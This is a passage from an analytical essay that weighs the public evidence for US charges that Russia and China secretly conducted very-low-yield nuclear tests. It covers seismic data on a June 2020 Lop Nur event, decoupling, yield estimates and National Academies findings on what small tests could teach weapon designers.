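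The Washington Times (2026) reported that DiNanno went further in March 2026, telling a Senate committee that covert tests had given Russia and China a major advantage in developing warheads. His claim about the tests' value adds no public evidence that Russia conducted them.

### The false alarm of 1997

American officials had suspected Russia long before 2019. On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya. American satellites had seen activity at the test site around that time. Ralph Alewine, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear treaty programmes, confirmed that the government had information about a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" in the area. An ordinary underground explosion of roughly 50 to 110 tons in hard rock would produce a tremor of that magnitude.

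Seismologists soon located the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. Several also found strong shear waves, which are typical of an earthquake. The CIA asked a panel of outside experts to review the case, and in November the agency announced that the event had not been nuclear and almost certainly had no connection with the activity on Novaya Zemlya. Schneider still quotes Alewine's remark among the signs of Russian testing, but does not mention this conclusion.

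The tremor was innocent but looked suspicious because it coincided with the activity. Seismologists could correct the mistake because they could use recordings from several stations to work out where the waves came from. A hydronuclear experiment would produce no such recordings, so if American analysts have misread activity at the site since then, outside scientists have no comparable way to find the error.

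Suspicion continued after the false alarm, but not all the agencies shared it. Schneider cites a March 2001 New York Times article reporting that some intelligence analysts had concluded that Russia was secretly setting off small nuclear blasts. A year later the newspaper reported that some CIA analysts thought Russia "may already have detonated tiny nuclear devices". The DIA's 2019 statement, made on behalf of the whole government, suggests that these analysts' view later prevailed, but it does not show what persuaded the others.

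### What Russian scientists have said

The most useful public evidence for the charge comes from Russians. Schneider quotes a 2000 book by V. A. Logachev and other Russian weapon designers that says Russia had carried out "numerous" hydrodynamic and hydronuclear experiments at Novaya Zemlya since 1994. In 2011 Vladimir Belous, a retired major general, wrote that a series of hydronuclear tests there in 1994 and 1995 had a total yield of 10 kilograms of TNT.

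These accounts make it likely that Russia ran such experiments in the mid-1990s, while it was observing its moratorium. They come from people who were describing their own country's programme and had no obvious reason to invent a breach. But the tests that Belous described took place before Russia accepted a zero-yield treaty in May 1996. Logachev and his co-authors covered a longer period but did not separate the experiments by year or type, and those after 1996 may all have been subcritical.

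Russian officials have also used "hydronuclear" loosely. In April 1999 Viktor Mikhailov, the former atomic energy minister, said that Russia would hold "so-called" hydronuclear experiments with practically no release of nuclear energy. He could have meant subcritical experiments, or ones that went slightly supercritical and released energy equivalent to a few grams of TNT. His other remarks, about using hydronuclear experiments to keep weapons reliable, do not make clear which he meant.

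A reported conversation from November 2003 is more damaging. Georgy Rykovanov, then director of the weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk, was visiting the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. According to an account that Schneider quotes, he told his hosts that Russia was conducting hydronuclear experiments at yields too low to detect. Russia had ratified the treaty by then. His remark fits George Miller's recollection that Russian laboratory experts in the 1990s considered anything "undetectable" to be allowed. If Rykovanov used "hydronuclear" in its usual sense, he was openly describing what the State Department would later call a violation. But the account is secondhand, and his mention of undetectable yields does not rule out subcritical work.

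### What outsiders can observe

The CTBTO has reported no nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya since the treaty opened for signature. The National Research Council put the network's detection threshold there at about 15 tons, so the network would probably have detected a larger explosion in close contact with the rock. But if a cavity in hard rock muffled the seismic waves by a factor of 20 to 40, an explosion of 300 to 600 tons would look no larger than one of 15 tons. Waveform matching would probably still detect many of these muffled explosions.

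That is good evidence against a programme of large Russian tests, but American officials have not publicly described such a programme. The 15-ton threshold is 15,000 times a yield of 1 kilogram.

The day after Ashley's speech, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), a research institute in California, said that its analysts had seen no alarming activity in satellite pictures of Novaya Zemlya. Jeffrey Lewis, a researcher there, said they had noticed a new facility at the site two years earlier. He thought it was "probably for subcritical testing" because it resembled the American facility for such experiments in Nevada.

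Lewis's reading offers an innocent explanation for the building, so construction at Novaya Zemlya is not by itself a sign of cheating. But it does not establish what happens inside, because scientists could run permitted and forbidden experiments in the same room, with the same deliveries, cables and vehicles outside. A forbidden experiment might differ only in using a little more plutonium or a slightly different arrangement of explosives, which no satellite could see.

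Russia also has steel containment vessels called Kolba (Russian for "flask"), which can hold an explosion equivalent to about 50 kilograms of TNT. Scientists place the plutonium and chemical explosive inside, and the vessel keeps the blast and radioactive debris out of the tunnel. The vessels have a lawful use, because subcritical experiments also scatter plutonium. American scientists use steel vessels for some of their subcritical experiments.

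The vessel's rating limits the combined chemical and nuclear energy to about 50 kilograms, so an experiment with 20 kilograms of chemical explosive could have a nuclear yield of roughly 30 kilograms. An experiment with that yield would be well above criticality and far beyond what the United States considers lawful. Yet even an explosion at the vessel's full rating would be 300 times smaller than the network's 15-ton threshold.

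Radioactivity would not help a distant observer either. A nuclear yield of 1 kilogram requires fissioning only about 0.06 milligrams of plutonium, and an intact vessel would hold nearly all the fission products.

Larger vessels are possible in principle. Schneider quotes a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study that suggested Russia might test even a 10-ton weapon inside a steel or composite container without shaking the ground. That yield is 200 times what a Kolba is known to withstand. The study was describing what Russia might build, so it is not evidence that such a container exists.

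### What it is reasonable to believe

It is more likely than not that Russia has conducted some slightly supercritical experiments since it signed the treaty in 1996. Russian authors describe hydronuclear work at Novaya Zemlya in the years just before the signing, and Rykovanov reportedly spoke of it as continuing in 2003. Russian laboratories had a use for these experiments and little reason to fear detection.

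The American finding adds some weight, but less than seven independent reports would, because the officials who wrote the seven yearly reports were probably drawing on much of the same secret material. The Biden administration's decision to keep the charge counts for more. That administration supported the test ban, and the charge gives the treaty's opponents an argument, so its officials had a political reason to drop the charge if they thought the intelligence was poor.

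Still, an outsider should hold this belief only tentatively. Gottemoeller presumably also had access to secret intelligence, and in 2015 she told Congress the opposite, or nearly the opposite, about Russia's activity this century. Ashley's answers suggest that part of the assessment rested on what Russian facilities could do. The rest may have come from an informant or an intercepted report, in which case the government may have reason to be more confident than the public.

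The evidence is weaker for recent years. The State Department did not know whether Russia held any supercritical experiments in 2019, suspended its concerns for 2020, and publicly reported nothing new for 2024. The main reason to think the experiments have continued is Cotton's statement that they are "not historic". Someone who trusts both the CIA and Cotton could reasonably accept this, but a more sceptical reader has no way to check it.

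The Russian accounts and the known vessels both suggest yields measured in kilograms or less. Nobody has published evidence that Russia has tested at yields of tens or hundreds of tons since 1990, and the detection record at Novaya Zemlya makes repeated tests on that scale unlikely.

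## The evidence on China's activity at Lop Nur

The charge against China includes a date, a time and a seismic recording, so scientists outside the American government can check part of it. They have had no comparable evidence for the charge against Russia. Until 2026, however, American officials were more cautious about China than about Russia. They listed suspicious activity at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang, but did not say that China had broken the test ban.

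### "Concerns" without a finding

Lieutenant General Robert Ashley of the Defense Intelligence Agency also discussed China in the May 2019 speech in which he accused Russia. He said that China might be preparing to use Lop Nur all year round and was still using explosive containment chambers, strong vessels like the Russian Kolba, at the site. *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos 2019) reports that the State Department repeated both points in its compliance report that August. The department also cited China's lack of transparency, and concluded only that these points "raise[d] questions" about China's adherence to zero yield.

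The department went a little further in another sentence, quoted by Liang, which said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". This was not an accusation, because a lawful subcritical experiment is also "weapon-related". *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, describes the passage as a concern that China had held several nuclear tests, which is more than the department wrote.

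According to the text Ford reproduces, the 2020 compliance report added that China had excavated extensively at Lop Nur in 2019 and had frequently blocked the flow of data from its own monitoring stations to the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna. The department now had "concerns" about China's adherence to zero yield.

The word "concerns" is weaker than a determination, and the evidence the department published would not have supported a determination. The United States also holds subcritical experiments in tunnels, some of them in steel vessels. Excavation and year-round work show that a government wants more underground space and is keeping the site busy. The blocked data are more suspicious, because subcritical experiments give a state no obvious reason to interrupt a seismic station. But China is secretive about most of its nuclear programme, and its neighbours' stations still record when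 it switches off its own. None of these activities shows that a chain reaction went supercritical.

Later compliance reports also raised concerns about Lop Nur, but no American official directly accused China of violating the test ban until February 2026.

### The charge of February 2026

In his Geneva speech of 6 February, Thomas DiNanno said that the United States "is aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests". He said China had used decoupling to hide the tests, but he gave a date for only one, 22 June 2020. He also said China had been preparing tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons".

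Christopher Yeaw gave the details on 17 February. According to the Hudson Institute transcript, he said a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich time, and that it came from "right near" the test site. The station, PS23 in the CTBTO's network, is about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion, and he ruled out an earthquake and a mining blast.

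Yeaw went further when a reporter asked about the yield, saying it was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs" that the test had been supercritical. The graphs alone could not show that, because seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. Either Yeaw had other information or he overstated what the recording shows.

Michael Gordon of the Wall Street Journal asked whether China had conducted any test with a yield of hundreds of tons, and how large the June 2020 test was. Yeaw answered that the size was "impossible to tell" from the magnitude, because the estimate depended on how well the cavity had muffled the explosion. He had nothing to add about tests of hundreds of tons. The American government has therefore made two claims, one about an explosion of unstated size and one about plans for explosions of hundreds of tons.

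According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the Washington Post reported on 9 March that American intelligence agencies believed China had held a series of "very-low-yield" tests at Lop Nur in recent years. If these were hydronuclear experiments, they would fit the containment chambers that worried officials in 2019, but their yields would be far too small to produce the magnitude 2.75 tremor of June 2020. Even the lowest yield estimate for that event is 60 times what a Kolba can hold. The earlier concerns and the alleged June 2020 test may therefore involve different kinds of activity, and evidence for one only weakly supports the other.

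### What the instruments recorded

The CTBTO at first reported nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February it reported two very small events that had occurred twelve seconds apart at 09:18. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, considers the change unexplained and suspects that the organisation and the American government had been in contact.

The CTBTO's procedures may be enough to explain the difference between the two statements. Kitov searched its main catalogue for 22 June and found only one event in a wide area around Lop Nur, an earthquake at 10:38. The tremors at 09:18 were evidently too weak to meet the catalogue's three-station rule. Analysts can look for much fainter signals when they know the exact minute than when they are searching a whole day, so the second statement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone concealed something in the first.

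The earthquake at 10:38 has caused some confusion. It came 80 minutes after the alleged test, and its waves were about thirteen times stronger. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, searched several public databases for seismic activity at the site. They found only this earthquake, about 200 kilometres away, and rightly discounted it. But public databases often omit tremors as small as magnitude 2.75 in remote regions, so their search could not rule out a tremor of that size at 09:18.

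Kitov carried out the most thorough public search. He compared recordings from the CTBTO's stations for 21 to 23 June with the stored waveforms of 76 earlier events, spread over an area about 750 kilometres across. His software found 30 events in the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Two thirds of the 30 occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., so Kitov attributed most of them to open-pit mining and other industry.

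Kitov does not identify any of the 12 as the alleged test, and his method was poorly suited to finding it. He knew the date only from news reports, was unsure of the time zone, and did not search for a signal at a particular minute. His stored waveforms came from a catalogue that began in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so they included no nuclear explosions at Lop Nur. A weak explosion might match none of them. The events he found were mostly in places already known for earthquakes or industry, and analysts have yet to confirm them by eye. His study shows that the region had many more small tremors than the official catalogue lists, but it neither supports nor undermines the American charge.

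### How far from the test site

Yeaw placed the event "right near" the test site, and SWP places it directly beneath. But the CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are farther from the site, at 40.65° north, 89.22° east and 41.08° north, 89.63° east. Osugi puts these points "a hundred and several dozens" of kilometres from the site, and the Deep Cuts Commission brief puts them more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge.

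If correct, that would nearly clear China, as the Kara Sea location cleared Russia in 1997. Seismologists had several good recordings of the 1997 event, but NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation, found the June 2020 event at only one station, in Kazakhstan, and warned that nobody could locate it precisely.

The earthquake at 10:38 gives an idea of how large the location error might be. Kitov reports the CTBTO's position for it, based on 19 wave arrivals. EMSC, a European earthquake centre, used 17 and placed it about 44 kilometres further east. The two organisations differed by that much over a clearly recorded earthquake, so either could be much further out with a tremor a thirteenth as strong and far fewer recordings.

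The CTBTO's positions for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. Two unrelated tremors within twelve seconds would be a remarkable coincidence in such a thinly populated desert, so both events probably came from the same place and at least one position is wrong by tens of kilometres. The published coordinates therefore count against the test site but don't rule it out. SWP mentions that national monitoring stations also recorded the event. These may have given a better position, but no government has published one, so there is currently no public evidence for the claim that the events were "beneath the test site".

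### Earthquake, chemical blast or nuclear test

The best argument for an explosion is NORSAR's finding of a high ratio of compressional to shear waves, which is typical of explosions. Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's work on test-ban verification, said the ratio was consistent with an explosion but that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Officially, NORSAR says it can neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

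Dando's main reservation is that he had a weak signal from one station. An earthquake sends out strong shear waves in some directions and weak ones in others, depending on how the fault is oriented. A station in a weak direction will record something that looks like an explosion. With stations on several sides, analysts could catch the mistake, because an explosion pushes outward fairly evenly and should look similar from all of them.

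Natural earthquakes occur near the site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, studied one of magnitude 4.8 and found that its waves were more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past Chinese tests. The earthquake's waves were over a hundred times stronger than those of the alleged test, and stations across central Asia recorded them. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of the event at 09:18, probably because there is too little data.

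SWP argues that the pair of signals strengthens the case for a nuclear test. It attributes the first signal to a nuclear explosion in a cavity and the second to the cavity's collapse twelve seconds later. That is possible, but earthquakes also come in pairs, when a small shock sets off another nearby. SWP's explanation also conflicts with Yeaw's account of a "singular explosion". If the cavity's roof did fall in within seconds, that would suggest that the explosion had broken the rock, in which case the muffling was probably less effective than SWP assumes in its yield estimate.

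Even if the event was an explosion, it need not have been nuclear. Ford quotes Yeaw as saying that 5 tons of conventional explosive in close contact with hard rock would have produced the same signal. That is less than a third the size of the American chemical explosion in Nevada in October 2023. PISM suggests that American analysts might have mistaken a conventional blast at Lop Nur, or a subcritical experiment, for a nuclear test. To match the signal, a subcritical experiment would need an unusually large amount of explosive, though a blast for construction or research would not. Rodgers and Bermudez raise the possibility that China was studying decoupling to recognise other countries' secret tests, which is the purpose the Americans give for their explosions in Nevada.

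Radioactive gas could have shown that the event was nuclear, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting any. Still, a nuclear explosion of a few tons makes little gas, a well-sealed tunnel may hold most of it, and the United States could have collected air samples without saying so. The lack of an announced detection makes a nuclear test somewhat less likely, and more so if the explosion was large.

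### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

The calculation starts with an explosion in close contact with hard rock. For magnitude 2.75, the usual formula for such rock, with a = 4.45 and b = 0.75, gives

log₁₀(yield) = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −2.27,

or 0.0054 kilotons, which is about 5 tons. Yeaw's figure, in Ford's account, is 10 tons. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons, and the National Research Council's conversion gives about 20. These estimates differ because researchers have few nuclear explosions this small from which to work out the formula. The magnitude is uncertain too. If the true value were 3.05 instead of 2.75, an ordinary error for a single station, the formula would give about 14 tons instead of 5.

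If China used a cavity, the actual yield was larger by roughly the decoupling factor, which depends on the rock. The sources disagree about the rock at Lop Nur. Liang reports that China held its tests there in granite or other kinds of rock, and the National Academies found no salt there thick enough for a decoupled test. Rodgers and Bermudez write that the site is built into a salt lake and is therefore well suited to decoupling. The region is named after a dry salt lake, but the lake bed is not a salt dome, and the tunnels in Rodgers and Bermudez's own pictures are the ones where China used to test. The factor for hard rock, an estimated 20 to 40, is therefore the better guide. For a long, tunnel-shaped cavity, it would be only about 5 to 10.

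| Yield if in close contact with rock | Basis | With a factor of 5–10 | With a factor of 20–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tons | NORSAR, low end | 15–30 tons | 60–120 tons |
| 5 tons | Common hard-rock formula | 25–50 tons | 100–200 tons |
| 10 tons | Yeaw | 50–100 tons | 200–400 tons |
| 15 tons | NORSAR, high end | 75–150 tons | 300–600 tons |
| 20 tons | National Research Council | 100–200 tons | 400–800 tons |

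The same tremor is thus compatible with a yield of anywhere from 3 to 800 tons. SWP multiplies Yeaw's 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons. This matches DiNanno's "hundreds of tons" but does not confirm it, because DiNanno was describing tests that China was preparing, and the match depends entirely on the multiplier. With a tunnel-shaped cavity, Yeaw's 10 tons becomes at most 100 tons.

SWP then argues that 200 to 400 tons is more than permitted experiments release, so the explosion was probably nuclear. This argument is circular, because the yield is that large only if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think China muffled it is the American claim that it was hiding a nuclear test. Someone who assumes an ordinary chemical blast gets a yield of a few tons from the same recording, which is not unusual.

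Ford uses the factor of 70 from the American test in salt, although that factor does not apply to granite. He suggests that a large steel vessel inside the cavity might muffle a test even more, but admits that no vessel could contain a blast of hundreds of tons. His example is Jumbo, a 214-ton steel container that the Manhattan Project built in 1945 and never used, which would probably have burst at a yield of 100 to 300 tons. He may be right that a vessel would absorb some of the shock before breaking, but he cites no experiment that measured this.

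Seismology alone cannot narrow the range of possible yields much. To narrow it further, analysts would need to know the size and shape of any cavity or learn the yield from a source inside the Chinese programme.

### What satellites can show

Digging a cavity leaves broken rock to dispose of. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 metres for a cavity that could hide a 1-kiloton explosion. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, so hiding 200 to 400 tons would require a radius of roughly 12 to 15 metres. Miners would have to remove 7,000 to 13,000 cubic metres of rock, as much as from 270 to 540 metres of tunnel five metres wide and high. Satellites could see a pile of that size, but China was already digging tunnels at the site, so nothing would show that the rock came from a cavity.

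Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared commercial satellite pictures of the northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They point out that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in those same tunnels without leaving any mark on the surface. An explosion that produced a magnitude of only 2.75 would probably not disturb the ground above a deep tunnel, and workers would have finished digging any cavity before the test, perhaps before March. The lack of visible change is therefore little evidence either way.

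Evidence from a longer period is more suggestive. SWP lists new roads, power lines, stores for high explosives, tunnels and vertical boreholes that analysts found in pictures from 2020 to 2024. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Brumfiel that China had also expanded staff housing and seemed to be "investing significantly" in the site's work. Much of this came after June 2020, so it bears more on the claim that China was preparing for larger tests than on the alleged test.

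China's expansion of Lop Nur is not strong evidence even that it is preparing for a secret test. Russia and the United States have also expanded their test sites, and all three governments may simply want to be ready in case another one resumes testing. China might drill the same boreholes as a precaution, even if it hoped never to use them.

### What secret intelligence could add

If DiNanno's phrase "designated yields" is accurate, the United States presumably has the secret sources that Ford infers, such as documents, intercepted messages or an informant. Such a source could also show whether China had dug a cavity and whether the device contained plutonium.

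How much the tremor adds to the evidence depends on whether the intelligence or the seismic signal came first. If Kitov's 30 events in three days were spread evenly over his search area, about one every two days would fall within 100 kilometres of any given point. So if an informant had given the Americans only the date, the chance of finding an unrelated tremor near Lop Nur that day would be about 40 per cent. If the informant had given the minute, the chance would be less than 1 in 2,000. The real figures could be much lower, since Kitov's events cluster away from the test site, or higher if his software missed many weak ones.

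Analysts could also have found the signal by searching years of recordings for small, explosion-like signals from the direction of Lop Nur. Such a search would eventually have turned up some, whether or not China was testing. No official has said how the government singled out 09:18 on 22 June 2020.

The delay in accusing China also needs explaining. The Biden administration was in office for four years after the alleged test and never publicly accused China of it. It may have wanted to protect a source, or the decisive information may have arrived later. Rodgers and Bermudez speculate that American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 helped analysts reinterpret older data, which would account for the firmer language. PISM, however, notes that members of Congress with access to the secret assessments of the Biden years have not disputed them, and infers that the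 agencies were confident. The members' silence is weak support because they are forbidden to discuss secrets, but opponents of American testing would have had a reason to hint at their doubts if the charge were poorly founded.

The public data make it nearly certain that something shook the ground at 09:18, but less certain that it was an explosion. They can't be used to determine whether any explosion was nuclear. On this evidence alone, a Chinese nuclear test is a possible explanation but not the most likely one, because small earthquakes and industrial blasts are common in the region.

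The American government's charge should raise that estimate, because it was specific and officials invited foreign seismologists to check it. Ford, who saw earlier intelligence on Lop Nur, also finds it credible. But the officials were also arguing for American tests, and Yeaw claimed more than the seismic record supports. Someone who moderately trusts American intelligence could reasonably estimate a 50 percent chance that China held some nuclear test that day. The claim that this test reached hundreds of tons deserves less confidence, because it also requires an effective cavity in hard rock, and neither DiNanno nor Yeaw has claimed that the test was that large.

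## What a weapons programme can learn from very small tests

A muffled test of 200 tons releases 20,000 times as much energy as a hydronuclear experiment of 10 kilograms. Both would break the American zero-yield standard, but a weapon designer would learn far more from the larger test. Expert committees of the US National Academies have twice assessed what states could gain by cheating at different yields, whether or not any state had tried it. The National Academy of Sciences published *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* in 2002, three years after the Senate rejected the treaty, and the National Research Council updated it in 2012.

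### Yields and purposes

The table takes its yield bands from the 2012 study and combines and summarises the purposes from both studies. The committees counted Russia and China among the experienced states.

| Yield | What experienced states could gain | What states with few or no tests could gain | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydronuclear, under 1 ton | Safety checks, answers to some questions about existing weapons, confidence in some very small weapons | General experience | High |
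| 1 to 100 tons | Low-yield weapons | Safety checks, work on simple weapons | Depends heavily on the place |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Trials of some new designs, checks on computer models | Better versions of simple weapons | Low unless muffled |
| Above 1 kiloton | New types of weapon, including strategic ones at the higher yields | More advanced weapons, eventually thermonuclear ones | Very low |

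The 2002 study used different thresholds. It ended the hydronuclear range at 100 kilograms, as Russia does, and set another threshold at 10 tons, which Kimball relies on.

A state can learn more from larger tests, but they are harder to hide. The National Research Council estimated that at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, a test could be no larger than about 200 tons, even in a cavity, to have a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection. Each further test adds to the risk of being caught, and nuclear powers have usually needed several before they trusted a new type of weapon. The council calculates that a state with a 90 per cent chance of hiding one test has only a 73 per cent chance of hiding three. By the same calculation, its chance of hiding ten is 35 per cent.

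A single test can still be worth the risk. The committee gives the example of a nuclear power that needs to confirm it has fixed an important fault in a warhead. It would learn what it needed from one explosion and could then stop.

### The American experiments of 1958 to 1961

The United States has used very small tests to check the safety of its warheads. Soon after its testing moratorium began in 1958, weapon scientists realised that in some warheads already in production, an accident that set off the chemical explosive at one point might also produce a nuclear yield. They could not hold ordinary nuclear tests, so they investigated with hydronuclear experiments, which have very small yields. Los Alamos carried out 35 of them, and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory carried out 11 at the Nevada test site.

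The 2002 National Academies study gives President Eisenhower's yield limit as 4 pounds of TNT equivalent (nearly 2 kilograms), and the 2012 National Academies study gives it as 1 pound. The difference hardly matters, because the largest energy release was less than a hundredth of the lower figure.

The experiments released almost no nuclear energy but answered an important, though narrow, question about weapons that the United States had already designed. The laboratories gave some thought to using hydronuclear experiments to develop new weapons, and dropped the idea when the moratorium ended in 1961. Their decision is weak evidence that the idea would have failed, because they could run full-scale tests again and would learn much more from them. A government that wants to appear to observe a test ban does not have that alternative.

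American laboratories have since found other ways to maintain their weapons. The JASON scientists concluded in 1994 that the United States did not need hydronuclear tests to maintain its stockpile if it had a strong research programme. Leaders of the weapons laboratories told the National Research Council's committee in 2009 that they would rather spend money on computer models and permitted experiments than on hydronuclear tests. Some specialists disagreed, because the tests would at least give staff practice in the skills needed for nuclear testing. The committee found that hydronuclear tests would be "of limited value" to the United States.

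That finding does not apply to Russia. Soviet scientists used very small chain reactions for research as well as safety, including in about 40 experiments between 1958 and 1963 on how plutonium and uranium behave under extreme conditions. The National Research Council concluded that such work played a much larger part in weapon development in the Soviet Union than in the United States. Russian designers may therefore know how to learn more from a tiny yield than American designers do.

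### How past testing changes the value

The United States has conducted 1,030 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union conducted 715, about 23 and 16 times as many as China's 45.

States with long testing records can learn more from very small tests but have less need of them. According to the National Academy of Sciences, inexperienced states lack the expertise to learn much from the very small tests they might be able to hide. Experienced states have that expertise, but they can already modify their weapons within the range of designs they have tested. The National Research Council noted that Russia and China had modernised their arsenals under the moratorium, and judged that they could probably continue to do so without testing.

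China has tested a narrower range of designs than Russia, so it has more to learn, but mostly from larger explosions. The National Research Council wrote that it was "not clear how China might utilize" hydronuclear tests, given its apparent lack of experience with them. Acton (2025), in *Trump Has an Out on Nuclear Testing. He Should Take It*, treats this as a reason to doubt that China is conducting hydronuclear tests.

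This is a modest reason at best. Chinese designers may see a use for the tests that the committee did not, and every country that has held hydronuclear experiments began without experience. It is also uncertain whether China lacks experience. An official of its weapons laboratory told two members of the committee that China does not conduct such tests, but he would probably have said so even if it did. A 2026 essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, suggests that supercritical tests could help both China and Russia somewhat in maintaining or modernising their weapons.

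### The claim that the tests improve weapons

In his May 2019 speech, Ashley said the government believed, based on its understanding of weapon development, that Russia's testing "would help it improve its nuclear weapon capabilities". He gave no details when his host asked how, according to Heinrichs's transcript.

Elsewhere in the speech Ashley mentioned Russian work on new strategic warheads, including a high-yield one for attacking buried command centres. He then made the bolder claim that Russia's approach to testing had enhanced the development of "these new warhead designs". *On Nuclear Testing and Outer Space Security* (Ford, 2026) quotes almost the same words from the State Department's 2020 report. The close match suggests that the State Department was repeating the earlier assessment, so its report adds little independent support.

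Ashley's claim is hard to reconcile with the National Research Council's finding that hydronuclear tests were unlikely to give Russia new strategic capabilities outside its test experience. Both could be right if the new warhead adapts a design that the Soviet Union tested at full yield. Small experiments might then help with changes of material or manufacture. But if Ashley meant that tests with kilogram yields had produced a new kind of strategic warhead, he contradicted that finding without giving a technical argument.

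Ashley said that China's rapid progress, along with the activity at its test site, raised questions about whether it could have done so much within the test ban. The National Institute for Public Policy goes further. It says in one paper that China has made "dramatic improvements" since 1992, through open testing until 1996 and covert low-yield testing after that, while the performance of American weapons stayed the same (National Institute for Public Policy).

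Better weapons are poor evidence of secret small tests. China's full-scale tests up to 1996 could account for much of the improvement, and the paper's claim does not separate their effect from that of any later tests. If China's newer warheads are close to designs it had tested by 1996, it could have built them without secret tests. If they are well outside that range, the National Research Council's analysis implies that China would have needed several tests of many kilotons, which monitors would probably have detected. Secret low-yield tests could have helped a little, but they do not explain the progress well in either case.

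Ford made a more cautious case in 2024, when he said that "there may be useful things to be learned" even from extremely small tests. That is hard to dispute, since the American experiments of 1958 to 1961 did teach something useful. But the possibility of learning something is not enough to support his later statement that adversaries "use such tests to improve their weapons".

### The claim that they add little

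Kimball concludes from the 2002 study that tests below 10 tons are of little or no use for designing new warheads, especially to the United States, Russia and China. The study largely supports his conclusion for full-scale weapons, as it says that hydronuclear yields are too low to give much information for designing them.

But the same study makes an exception for very small weapons. The National Academy of Sciences thought Russia could develop a 10-ton weapon using only tests with yields measured in kilograms, and be reasonably confident it would work. Some members of the Russian weapons establishment had publicly called for thousands of new battlefield weapons of 10 to 100 tons. So Kimball's summary is too sweeping if "new nuclear warhead design" includes weapons of that kind.

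The committees still doubted that secret tests would make much difference. In 2002 the Academy suggested that Russia might simply reduce the yield of an existing weapon, though it warned that designers would struggle to predict such low yields without testing. Ten years later the National Research Council wrote that Russia could "almost certainly" field new low-yield weapons based on past designs without new tests. It acknowledged that these weapons could threaten American allies near Russia's borders, but found no reason the United States would need to test in response.

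Acton says ultra-low-yield tests "probably won't help" Russia or China to make more effective weapons. He cites the National Research Council's conclusion about new strategic capabilities, but omits the preceding sentence, in which the council says hydronuclear tests could help Russia somewhat to maintain or modernise its stockpile. The full finding suggests a small benefit for Russia, which is compatible with Acton's broader argument that American testing would do more harm than good.

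In a New York Times report summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Has Restarted Low-Yield Nuclear Tests, U.S. Believes* (2019), other sceptics said that Russian warheads have very robust designs, so Russia would gain too little from significant cheating to justify the political damage of being caught. This is a good reason to doubt that Russia conducts tests large enough to shake the ground. It is a much weaker reason to doubt hydronuclear experiments, which are so unlikely to be detected that even a minor technical gain might seem worthwhile.

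### Better weapons and a greater threat

The accusers and their critics also judge the value of very small tests differently. Ashley and Ford ask whether the tests improve Russian and Chinese weapons, while the National Academies mainly asked whether they make those weapons more dangerous to the United States. Making a Russian warhead less likely to explode in an accident, for example, improves the weapon without increasing the threat to the United States.

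The National Academy of Sciences applied the same reasoning to reliability. Russia can already destroy the United States with weapons it has tested. Using secret tests to keep those weapons reliable would make it no more dangerous than keeping them reliable without tests. The committee added that such tests might even be less threatening than the alternatives, because a Russia that lost confidence in its warheads might build more of them to compensate, or openly abandon the treaty to resume testing.

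This argument assumes that the United States can maintain its own weapons without tests. The committee judged that it could, but critics of the treaty have long disagreed. Paul Robinson, who had warned in the 1990s of an "intolerable disadvantage", took part in a discussion of the 2012 study soon after its release. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012) shows that the study did not end the disagreement among technically trained defence specialists.

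### Kilograms in Russia, perhaps hundreds of tons in China

Much of the disagreement about the value of very small tests comes from assuming different yields. The public evidence suggests that Russia's alleged tests had yields equivalent to kilograms of TNT or less, which is in the hydronuclear range. Such tests would probably help Russia with safety, maintenance and perhaps some very small weapons. The benefit would be real but limited for a country that has already conducted 715 tests, and the National Academies' findings give little reason to expect it to change the military balance.

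If the tremor of June 2020 was a Chinese nuclear test, its yield could have been anywhere from 3 to 800 tons, on either side of Kimball's 10-ton line. A yield of around 10 tons is within the range in which the National Research Council thought experienced states could develop low-yield weapons. At several hundred tons, China could also try out some new designs. Liang applies the council's 2012 study to the charge and points out that the alleged test would have had far fewer uses if it was a hydronuclear experiment.

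Even tests of several hundred tons would be of limited use. Schneider thinks they could show whether the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon works. A National Academy of Sciences committee agreed that tests approaching 1 or 2 kilotons could help to partly develop a first stage. But China already has fully tested first stages. The committee argued that replacing them with one tested only at low yield would give China no new capability and less confidence in its arsenal. It concluded that China could not develop a new strategic warhead with tests small enough to hide.

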